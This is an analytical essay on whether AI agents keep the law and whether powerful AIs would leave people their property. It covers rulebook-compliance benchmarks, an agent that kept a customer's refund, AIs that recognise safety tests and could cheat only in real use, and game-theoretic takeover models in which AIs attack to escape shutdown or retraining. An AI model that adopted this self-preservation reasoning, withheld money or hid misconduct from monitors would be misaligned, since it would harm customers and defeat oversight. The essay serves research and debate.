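Broader tests measure how well models follow their makers' rulebooks as a whole. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave. It generated prompts for each statement and had the developer's own models judge the answers. Compliance fell short by as much as 20%. OpenAI reports that its models' compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

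These figures cover tone and personality as well as law, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that the model breaks the law 13% of the time. They show that writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it, but they are little evidence of how an agent handles a bank account.

### How to measure lawful conduct

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey from January 2026, concludes that developers don't generally design current systems to comply with the law, even though rulebooks such as OpenAI's require compliance. It proposes a research programme to fill this gap by using law in three ways.

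Law can supply the rules an AI follows. An AI that builds a website would check the licence on a photograph before using it, as a human designer should. But if the user is in Texas, the server in Ireland and the photographer in Japan, the AI may face three different copyright laws, and the survey leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which one applies.

Lawyers' methods of interpretation can also help an AI with instructions that aren't laws. Suppose a company tells its AI to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts using public information. The AI could look at how similar cases were decided and consider the instruction's purpose.

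Legal institutions can serve as models for relationships between AIs and people. For example, an assistant that handles someone's money could follow the duties of a human agent, which include staying within its authority, avoiding conflicts of interest and asking when an instruction is unclear.

The survey recommends checking whether any of this works by watching what agents do in realistic tasks. Most existing tests measure how well a model performs legal work rather than whether it complies with the law, and several of the compliance tests cover only narrow areas such as European data protection law. Researchers would also need to run each test under varied conditions, because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next, and have lawyers review the results by hand, because developers have an incentive to game a benchmark.

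The survey also calls for comparisons with people doing similar tasks. Vending-Bench would benefit from one, because many people told to do whatever it takes in a business game might also keep the refund.

An AI that breaks property and contract law less often than people do could still do more damage in total, because many copies of it can work at once. If an agent cheats in one deal out of ten thousand and its copies make a million deals a day, together they cheat about a hundred times a day.

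### Why knowing the law is different from keeping it

Claude could almost certainly have explained that price-fixing is illegal if asked. The gap between knowing the law and obeying it comes partly from motivation and partly from the way law works.

Many legal duties depend on what is reasonable. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent may do whatever the agent "reasonably understands" to be needed for the job. If you tell an agent to send a document overnight for at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m., the agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that seems less dependable. An agent who spends $150 without authority owes you the extra $50.

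An AI shopping agent once paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. Riedl and Desai point out that paying so much is less clearly a mistake just after an outbreak of bird flu, when an agent has to weigh the higher cost against going without a staple food. A fixed price limit would be wrong as soon as conditions changed, so the agent has to judge what its particular client would want.

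Other duties depend on intent. In American law, breaking a promise is generally fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it. Claude broke a promise if it meant to pay the refund when it wrote to the customer and later changed its mind, but it committed something like fraud if it never meant to pay. The email and the unpaid refund are the same in both cases. A court would infer a human shopkeeper's intent from the circumstances. With an AI, investigators can also read the reasoning it wrote before it acted, but *Legal Alignment* warns that such reasoning is often an unreliable guide to why a system acted. The paper also expresses doubt that concepts such as *mens rea*, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require, suit AI at all.

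Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI avoid having to treat the AI as a legal person by referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This doesn't remove the problem of intent, because a human who takes someone else's umbrella by mistake hasn't stolen it.

Civil law is often easier to apply than criminal law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, after the chatbot had misinformed a customer about a discounted fare (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The tribunal did not have to work out what the chatbot intended. Much of contract law does not require this either, because it depends on what the other side could reasonably take the words to mean, so a constraint built on it would be easier to apply to AIs than one built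 on the criminal law of theft and fraud.

Human law also relies on punishment. Holmes's "bad man" breaks the law when the gain is greater than *pF*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the severity of the penalty. For a person, *F* may include damages, prison and a lost career. Riedl and Desai point out that software agents face no such penalties. *F* is zero for an AI that has no money to repay the $50 it overspent and no goals that punishment would frustrate.

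The law therefore has to penalise the people and companies behind the AI and rely on them to control it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, state that its rules do not replace legal requirements and that users who break the rules may lose access. But before a court can penalise anyone, it has to find out who was responsible. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are promoting their own system for registering agents, which gives them a reason to stress the problem, but the problem is real, especially when agents from several companies do something unlawful together.

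Courts are also slow, and any judgment in California's lawsuit against OpenAI will come long after the events. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including an incident in July that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards.

The chance of detection, *p*, can be low as well. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI that finds the same product at $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the AI has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

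Developers can do what no police force can: put an AI through the same temptation thousands of times, read every message it writes, and retrain it if it cheats. A human shopkeeper who quietly withholds a small refund will hardly ever get caught, but Andon Labs caught Claude doing this by reading its logs. However, a system that loses reward only when someone notices its fraud may learn to hide the fraud. Some systems can already recognise safety tests, according to *Legal Alignment*, and an AI that can tell a test from a real sale could pay every refund in the tests and withhold refunds from real customers.

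## Why would AIs leave people their property once they could take it?

Training may teach an AI to leave people's property alone, but training sometimes fails, and a strong enough AI could ignore fines, courts and attempts to switch it off. Several writers have asked whether such an AI would still have a selfish reason not to steal. They mostly assume that its goal is something like making paperclips, with no concern for people, and that it will steal if stealing helps it reach that goal.

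### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company may delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI resists, the government will probably side with the company. An AI that can plan ahead will expect this and has a reason to act first.

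Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other side for good, or ignore the other side and get on with its own projects. Switching off or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The payoffs are invented, and what matters is how they compare:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
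| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If AIs expect humans to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. If they expect humans to ignore them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy for AIs and, because the game is symmetrical, for humans too. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both ignored each other. This result depends on the assumption that attacking works better than defending, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would give a less hopeless game.

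Threatening to punish AIs doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. Treating them less harshly doesn't reliably help either. Suppose the law forbade companies to delete AIs but still let companies take nearly all of the AIs' working time. AIs would accept this only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would prefer it to leaving AIs alone only if humans got more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 could satisfy both, with 1,500 for AIs and 3,500 for humans, but no split of 3,999 could. A treaty never to attack would be worthless too, because an attack by either side would leave no court to enforce it.

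### What trade would change

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, every such deal is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, but a buyer who takes the vaccine and withholds the computing time gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. If the seller can sue, a buyer who cheats has to compensate the seller and pay some legal costs, and ends up with 2, which is less than the buyer would get from honest trade.

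A trade gains each side only 3, while a successful attack gains the winner 5,000. But the winner then has nobody left to trade with. If the two sides keep trading instead, each will have made 5,001 after 1,667 deals.

This sum treats a gain in the distant future as worth just as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just raise the number of deals required, but that is too optimistic. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With a deal every day, an AI could value next year's gains almost 20% less than this year's and still prefer trade. With one deal a year, it would prefer to attack if it discounted next year's gains by more than 0.06%.

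When the trade will end also matters. An AI deciding whether to attack already has its past earnings, so only future deals can restrain it. If it knew that people would have nothing to sell after 2060, it would have no reason to hold back after that. People could work this out too, which would give them a reason to attack earlier, while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs a game with no fixed last round.

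Even if trade is worth more than war in the long run, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so each side has to trust the other. Let *V* be the long-run value of trade to each side and *p* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is better when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*). A side should therefore trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one in two when *V* is 6,000, or below five in six when *V* is 10,000. This is why Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People would be giving up free labour they could easily have taken, a convincing way to show that they mean to trade.

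Research on human conflict gives some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as linked it to conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, these studies involved only humans, and neither side had become useless to the other.

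### What would people have to sell?

The argument works only if AIs continue to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every valuable job more efficiently than people, but think people could still find work through comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay $300 to an accountant who takes an hour, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

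Whether an AI would leave people their property depends on what it is short of. An AI short of advanced chips can keep people around, since they don't need those chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy will do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage guarantees that two parties can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that trading is better than taking what the other party owns. Hanson's horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after cars arrived, but most of them still produced less than they cost to keep. To be worth trading with, people would similarly have to produce more for the AIs than the AIs could get from the land and power that people use.

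War also destroys resources, which gives AIs another reason to settle, though a settlement can keep the peace without protecting anyone's existing property. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both are better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than that. But if AIs were 99% certain to win and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect 98% from fighting. A deal acceptable to both sides would then leave people with between 1% and 2%, even if they had owned half of everything before.

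Salib and Goldstein intend their plan for AIs of intermediate strength. Weak AIs are easy to control with or without rights. Rights also make no difference with AIs so strong that they risk nothing by fighting and need nothing from people: "We are dead either way." But an AI of intermediate strength could use its earnings to become that strong. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would take away some of their money or rights if they disobeyed. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would gain less by defeating humanity.

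### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi thinks AIs would have reason to respect people's property even if nobody wanted to hire a person again. His example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the war that followed. Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. People in Ohio would wonder whether they were next, and would work and invest less.

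Assadi argues that AIs would reason about property as people do, whether or not they shared human feelings about it. Those feelings aren't very old. Hunter-gatherer bands commonly make successful hunters share their meat, and ridicule, ostracize or occasionally kill those who refuse. Assadi concludes that large societies protect property because it helps strangers coordinate, which AIs would also need to do.

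Assadi gives no formula, but a simple one shows what he needs. Suppose a coalition of AIs has wealth *W* and could seize people's wealth, *H*. Let *r* be the amount by which the seizure raises the coalition's own risk of later losing everything. The seizure is a bad bet if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

*rW* > *H*, or *r* > *H*/*W*

If the coalition holds 60% of the world's wealth and people hold 5%, the extra risk must exceed 5/60, or about 8%, to deter theft. The threshold is slightly lower, 5/65, if the coalition could also lose the stolen property. If people hold only 0.01%, an extra risk of under 0.02% is enough. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, and by this reasoning people would become safer as their share shrank. In a vastly richer economy, 0.01% could still provide a comfortable living.

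But AIs might gain more than the property itself. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, said that early AIs' main reason to kill people would be that people might stop them or build rival AIs. The gain from removing that threat has to be added to *H*, and it doesn't shrink as people get poorer. Assadi replied that AIs with legal rights would have less to fear from people.

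If the robbery frightens other AIs, or makes them think the robbers should lose their own property, *r* may be high enough to protect even a small human share. If everyone sees robbing people as a special case, *r* is zero and the coalition gains by taking even their last 0.01%. The coalition's strongest members may be quite sure that nobody will ever rob them, so the risk has to deter the weaker members whose help they need.

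### Who would take the victims' side?

Grace reached a similar view while trying to understand why Hanson trusted law so much. She had assumed that law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but then realized she had been picturing one powerful AI facing one person. Law works through a large group whose members have all committed to side with whoever is attacked, so a strong robber always faces a stronger group.

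Plotters who want to rob a minority face two obstacles, neither of which depends on anyone being kind. First, they have to persuade most of the group to switch sides at about the same time, and the risk of getting caught grows with each recruit because anyone they approach may report them. Second, if they succeed, they belong to a smaller group that has just shown how easily a majority can rob a minority, and many of them could expect to be in the next minority.

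Grace also considered how much of the law's strength comes from human compassion and conformity, which AIs might lack. She suggested looking at how well the law protects people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She believed it still protected them much better than nothing would, but she hadn't studied the question closely.

In her view it doesn't matter much if people have no power, provided that there are many powerful AIs and none of them can easily assemble a majority. She worried about a clear line between the future robbers and their victims. If everyone can see the line, each AI will expect the others on its side to join in, and the plotters hardly need to talk to one another. A clear line also makes it easier to believe that the robbery won't happen again, because no other group stands out so obviously, and so *r* in the formula falls towards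 zero.

Grace therefore hoped for many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, so that it would be hard to say where humanity ended. She also thought having one law for people and another for machines would be terrible. This fits Hanson's condition that robots use the same law among themselves as with people. A shared law isn't a complete safeguard, because AIs could keep the courts, the land registers and all of contract law, and change only the rule about who may sue.

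### Sparing the useful, or sparing only AIs

Filan argued on AXRP that AIs could settle on a rule that protects everyone who does useful work. People in Ohio can imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place because the two groups are much alike and both produce things that others want. People who had come to live only on income from their property would produce nothing, so working AIs could seize that property without suggesting that workers were in danger.

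Assadi argues that working AIs will become obsolete too, so they have reason to protect the property of those who no longer work. He imagines three grades of AI, with the weakest just above people in ability. If the stronger AIs rob people for being useless, the weakest will expect the same treatment once better models replace them, and by then they may have savings to protect.

This is a good answer for an AI that expects to outlive its usefulness and can't do anything about it. A paperclip AI would care about its savings even when it was no longer useful, because they could still buy paperclips. But Filan pointed out that it might be able to upgrade itself. It could also leave its money to a newer AI with the same goal, if it knew how to build one, so its wealth would always belong to a useful AI. Assadi said that if AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely, perhaps people can too. Filan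 thought this would be harder for people, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while human brains didn't evolve that way.

Filan also raised the case of a top group of AIs that will never become obsolete. Suppose they do 60% of the world's work, weaker AIs do 40% and people do none. Assadi thought that robbing people would still hurt the top group, because the weaker AIs would be frightened and demand higher wages or refuse to work. Filan replied that the top group could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of itself on their computers, a temptation that human conquerors don't have. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centres. He also thought that small, cheap models would always be the best choice for simple jobs, so if the top group killed the weaker AIs, it would just have to build more of them. Neither could say whether valuable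 computers would be easy to destroy.

People's treatment of animals is a problem for Assadi's argument. If people feared setting a bad precedent for stronger beings, they might have stopped killing pigs. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never wondered how future AIs will treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, though they have thought about how future AIs might treat them. This is weak evidence about AIs, but it suggests that worrying about stronger beings can have little effect on how someone treats weaker ones.

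Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argues more directly against the idea of a shared system. He thinks property always rests on force, and that titles are only entries in government databases. In his view, many AIs might benefit from respecting one another's property, as states benefit from international law. But he thinks those agreements wouldn't include people, just as human contracts don't include dogs that mark trees.

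One reader replied that animals keep to territorial boundaries surprisingly well. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that a simple rule of fighting for what you hold and giving way when someone else holds it can beat both always fighting and always giving way. The rule needs no human values, which supports Assadi's argument. But it is stable against always fighting only if the harm from losing a fight outweighs the value of the prize. An AI that could take people's land at almost no risk would gain by breaking the rule.

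Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against people just because the two are different. Most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and he expects people and AIs to work together in the same organisations, so a conflict could just as easily set one mixed group against another. He thinks AIs could unite if all of them were denied rights. His view is plausible while people still do a good part of the work. Once people do none of it, Lermen's line between those inside the system and those outside becomes easier to draw, because it coincides with Filan's line between the useful and the useless.

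### AIs that act as one

AIs would have reason to fear having their own property taken next only if there were many of them with different goals. An AI stronger than everyone else combined would have no such reason, and neither would a large number of AIs that cooperated perfectly. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one model might count as a single player if they had the same goals and could coordinate, which is one reason they oppose a right for AIs to copy themselves freely.

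Assadi expects AIs to be better than people at working together but not perfect. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal if each has strengths it doesn't want to reveal, or if neither can commit to keeping it. Assadi doubts that AIs could prove their honesty by showing each other their code, as some writers imagine, because neural networks are hard to interpret even for themselves. Rival AIs might also jointly build a new AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in that AI.

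AIs could also coordinate so much better than people that they cooperate with each other and leave people out, as people leave out ants. Assadi borrowed Grace's explanation that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, and that people might well hire ants to clean pipes if ants could understand an offer. He added that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, although the man may never understand how Amazon works. Filan answered that AIs might make another leap as large as human language, and people would then seem to them much as ants seem to us. Assadi thought that if only some AIs made the leap, the rest would have reason to worry about how they treated people.

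The example of Amazon and the ice cream seller is weaker than it looks because both are subject to a state that is stronger than either of them and would punish a theft. It shows that property rights can survive a large gap in sophistication when someone else enforces them, but it leaves open who would enforce them against AIs.

Having many different AIs also creates a risk, because any of them could be the first to steal. Filan imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to seize people's property, and that one seizure could break the norm and lead to others. With 100 such AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but hoped that the other AIs would step in to protect the system they relied on.

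### How fast the AIs arrive

Whether many AIs have similar strength depends partly on how quickly they improve. If one system goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly superior ability within days, it never has to join the human economy. If AIs improve over decades, they will have time to acquire savings, creditors and business partners under existing law.

To estimate how likely the fast version is, Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which AIs do the research that improves AI software. In the model, *r* (unrelated to the risk *r* above) is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency makes research twice as fast, but discoveries also get harder, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last one. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.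 For example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before if *r* is 2, and twice as long if *r* is 0.5.

Estimates of *r* are very noisy. Assadi considers the one from computer chess the most reliable, and it is the lowest. He puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 at about 50%. He then puts the chance of an explosion lower, at between 5% and 10%, because past progress also relied on more chips and more data. During a sudden explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed, and AIs would have to produce all their new data themselves.

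Another reason he expects a gradual change is that AIs' abilities are very uneven. At the start of 2026, he noted that they could solve competition mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. That example has dated quickly, but his general point is that AIs won't pass people in every skill at once, so for a time each will need the other. How long that period lasts matters more than whether it exists, since a few years might not be enough for AIs to come to depend on human property law.

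On AXRP, Assadi conceded that property rights aren't a good solution if a single AI races ahead. He thought one AI improving slowly, or twenty improving very fast, would also be more dangerous than many improving slowly. He put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5% to 10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, but they imply that he thinks his plan might halve the risk.

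### Property kept by training

Lermen also doubts that a benevolent AI would leave property as it is. If it cared about people, he says, it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over. If he is right, people could lose their property to a benevolent AI as well as to a selfish one.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that AIs might be neither, and might simply follow their specification, a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, in the spirit their developer intended. He expects such documents to instruct an AI to serve its users well, obey national law and accept changes from a corporate board, much as one would instruct a good remote worker. If these instructions still hold when AIs become vastly more capable than people, governments could ask them for advice, and the new economy would grow out of the old one. Money could keep its value,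 since the politicians and company owners in charge would benefit from that and nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

Alexander's route depends on training, not on a balance of power between AIs or a use for human labour. He agreed that if the training fails, nobody keeps anything. One reader objected that current models cheat at programming tasks, so they can't have absorbed their specifications. Alexander accepted that no existing method works fully, but he saw no reason to think this one was less likely than the others to succeed in the end. Lermen thought the specifications were written for chatbots and would not fit a system that could take over the world. OpenAI has since rewritten its specification with more capable models in mind, but understanding a better document doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

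Someone could also change the document. Lermen doubts that a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him would step down because the board had the legal right to dismiss him. Alexander thinks such an AI would be hard to get, because the executive would have to put his plan in a public document or persuade the staff who train the AI to follow a secret one. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. Another reader asked whether the whole company might use the AI to benefit itself at everyone else's expense, which would need no conspiracy against colleagues. Alexander's hospital comparison doesn't address that case, though outside governments might prevent it if they were watching closely enough.

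Grace's system works because bystanders take the victim's side, but even perfectly trained AIs wouldn't necessarily do so. Lermen points out that OpenAI's specification told models not to enforce the law on their own initiative, which he thinks contradicts the hope that AIs will uphold property rights. The two are consistent if respect for property is only a constraint on an AI's own actions, but then the AI won't step in when another developer's AI robs a landowner. People would need police who could stop that other AI, and the police would probably need powerful AIs of their own.

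## What does history show about property between unequal powers?

Writers often cite history when arguing about whether AIs would let people keep their property. Guive Assadi cites the Soviet economic collapse after 1918 and adds that even conquerors seldom took everything. Lermen points to the Aztecs, who had gold but couldn't defend it against Spain. Both writers omit much of what historians know about these cases, and some of what they omit changes which side the cases support.

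### What ruined Soviet Russia?

War Communism was the Bolshevik policy, from 1918 to 1921, of nationalising industry, suppressing private trade and seizing peasants' grain. On AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Koenker's *Urbanization and Deurbanization in the Russian Revolution and Civil War* (1985) supports the population figure. It reports that Petrograd shrank from 2.5 million people in 1917 to 700,000 in 1920, while Moscow lost half of its 2 million, a combined fall of 62%. Wages may have fallen further than Assadi said. Harrison and Markevich's *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (2012) estimates that money wages at the end of the civil war were worth 4% of their prewar value in real terms, though workers also lived on barter and on goods that factories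 handed out.

But Russia was fighting a civil war at the same time, straight after a world war. Knowing when each part of the economy fell helps separate the causes. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) reconstructs Russia's national income year by year, largely from production records for dozens of crops and goods. The figures below are percentages of the 1913 level, within the later Soviet borders.

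| Year | Large industry | Small industry | Farming | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 74 | 61 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 49 | 53 | 41 |
| 1920 | 17 | 44 | 50 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 49 | 45 | 37 |
| 1927/28 | 118 | 100 | 111 | 97 |

More than a third of Russia's fall in income per person had happened by 1917, mostly before the Bolsheviks took power. The next big drop came in 1918, before the fiercest fighting between the Red and White armies. Large industry, which the Bolsheviks nationalised that June, lost more than half of its remaining output that year, while the output of small workshops, which they didn't fully take over until 1920, hardly declined.

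Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut their sowings by 20% in provinces with fighting and by 12% in provinces without any. If sowings would have fallen by 12% everywhere without the fighting, then the fighting explains only about 8 of the 20 percentage points. Hunger also seems to have driven more people out of the cities than fighting did. Koenker found that Samara, which was close to sources of grain, grew by 84% between 1910 and 1920, although it was at one time a centre of White Army activity.

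Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation and rule by decree probably did more damage than the fighting. That seems right, but the evidence is weak in places. The records for 1918 are the worst of the period, and the big factories had depended on war orders that were bound to shrink. Markevich and Harrison also mention the historian Lars Lih's point that peasants had little reason to grow extra grain even without the seizures, because there was almost nothing to buy with the money. Bad weather also contributed to the famine of 1921, when hunger and disease may have killed more than five million people.

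A harder problem for Assadi is that the damage came from dispossessing producers, not landlords. The Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it and factories from the people who knew how to run them. They also dispossessed the landlords, the closest thing in Russia to people who live purely on what they own, and peasant communities took over most of the estates. In 1921 the government began to allow private trade again, but it never gave the estates back. By 1927/28 farm output was 11% above its 1913 level. The recovery was incomplete, with income per person still about a quarter below its prewar trend, but it didn't depend on the landlords.

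Ruin didn't reliably deter those who seized property either. Lenin had predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months. The Bolsheviks intensified War Communism in 1920 and gave it up only when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened a new civil war. A few years later Stalin went back to taking grain by force, now with a much stronger state. Markevich and Harrison report that between 1930 and 1932 income per person rose by 1% while consumption fell by 14%, and that the famine that followed killed about 6 million people. It was a catastrophe for the peasants, but production held up and Stalin stayed in power. AIs strong enough to seize everyone's property would presumably have similar control, though they might foresee the damage better than Lenin did.

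### The Cherokee and the Supreme Court

Assadi accepts that the United States took nearly all of the Cherokee's land, but thinks it was a mistake even in selfish terms. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the Cherokee to take up modern farming, which might have needed only a tenth of their land, and to trade away the rest. Andrew Jackson expelled them instead. Assadi blames racism and a government too weak to keep settlers out, and argues that the expulsion gave tribes further west good reason not to trust American treaties.

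The Cherokee had gone a long way towards joining the American legal system. A treaty of 1791 guaranteed their remaining land, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. When Georgia imposed its own laws on them, they went to court. The Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's case in 1831 because the Nation wasn't a foreign state. A year later a white missionary, Samuel Worcester, won *Worcester v. Georgia*, in which the court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

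Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white Georgians by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their own government, signed a treaty giving up the whole territory, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers drove out most of the Cherokee who remained. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 people died.

The policy led to a war against the Seminoles in Florida, who also refused to leave. The war cost tens of millions of dollars, and about 1,500 American servicemen died in it. But the federal government paid for the soldiers, while the lottery winners got farms and, in some cases, gold. A robbery can leave the stronger side worse off overall and still go ahead if the people who gain from it don't bear the losses.

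White Georgians also don't seem to have concluded that their own farms would be taken next. Georgia had drawn the kind of clear line that worried Grace, even barring Indians from testifying in court against whites. In the earlier formula, *r*, the robbers' extra risk of losing their own property, was close to zero.

Filan pointed out on AXRP that Jefferson's plan also involved taking land. Assadi agreed that the sale would have been "semi-coerced", and called the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. So even on his account, a rational stronger power might take 90% of a weaker one's land and let it survive on the rest. He doesn't rule out something similar happening to people, especially if they deny AIs all rights and end up fighting them.

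### Conquerors who needed the conquered

Assadi is right that conquerors often leave a lot in place. After the Spanish defeated the Aztecs in 1521, descendants of the emperor Moctezuma became Spanish nobles. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought on the Spanish side, kept some of its lands. A few thousand Spaniards couldn't have governed millions of people without such help. But Lermen is right about the gold. The Spanish seized what they could find and tortured the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, to make him reveal more.

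The conquest was a catastrophe for most people, with disease causing many of the deaths, but some communities fared far better than others. In *Pandemic Spikes and Broken Spears*, Diaz-Cayeros, Espinosa-Balbuena and Jha (2022) traced settlements through Aztec tribute rolls and early colonial censuses. After accounting for disease and for where Spaniards chose to settle, they found that settlements lasted longer and kept more people if they had skills or resources that were valuable in world trade and that outsiders could neither copy nor seize.

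The best example is cochineal, a red dye made from insects that live on cactus. Diaz-Cayeros and Jha (2022), in *Conquered but not Vanquished*, describe it as the colony's most valuable processed good. It was fragile, and making it depended on the producers' unwritten knowledge, so driving them away would have cut off the supply. Because towns that were good at making cochineal might have been stronger to begin with, the study used small differences in local climate that made some places better suited to the insects. It found that cochineal towns were more likely to survive the conquest and the colonial era. Survival is a low standard, since a town can survive while its people lose much of what they own.

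Assadi also tells the story of Yelü Chucai, an official who is supposed to have talked the Mongols out of killing the Chinese and turning their farmland into pasture. His argument that it would be better to let the Chinese keep working and tax them depends on there being some work to tax.

Assadi's example of holdings that lasted is British India, where some royal houses, such as Hyderabad's, kept their lands until 1948. He leaves out that many of them nearly lost everything a century earlier. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company, which ruled for Britain, annexed several states whose princes had died without a natural heir, and it annexed Awadh for alleged misrule. Resentment over these annexations helped cause the rebellion of 1857. Several dispossessed families joined it, but many princes who still had their thrones stayed loyal, and Britain could hardly have won without them.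 In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the annexations largely stopped.

This history supports Assadi's argument better than anything he says about India. The takings frightened people who hadn't yet lost anything, and the taker had to stop because it needed them. But the protection covered rulers, while Indian peasants went on paying heavy land taxes and could lose their fields if they fell behind.

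### Tasmania after the first twenty years

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. By his account, the islanders had lost most of their technology through long isolation, and the Europeans had no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks the enormous gap in ability and the lack of a shared legal system explain the outcome.

Historians would dispute the claim about negotiation. The British settled Tasmania in 1803, and the worst violence began only in the mid-1820s, as sheep farms spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds. The Aboriginal people fought back effectively, killing more than 200 colonists. From 1830 George Augustus Robinson, a colonial government agent, travelled among the surviving groups and persuaded them to stop fighting and move to Flinders Island, where most of them died. The historian Henry Reynolds argues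 that Robinson persuaded them with promises that the government then broke. In 1846 some survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement.

The colonists could negotiate, but nothing forced them to keep a bargain. Assadi describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, but there are Aboriginal Tasmanians today, many of them descended from women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands.

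### Secure property, but for whom?

"Unbundling Institutions" (2005), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, is the best-known attempt by economists to measure the value of secure property across many countries. It separates protection against seizure by governments and powerful elites from the quality of contract enforcement between private citizens. Because wealth can also improve institutions, a simple comparison of countries would mix up cause and effect. The paper therefore looks at former European colonies and uses differences that date back to colonisation. Death rates among early settlers and population density before colonisation predicted how well property was protected against seizure, while having a legal system that came from Britain predicted how easily people could enforce contracts.

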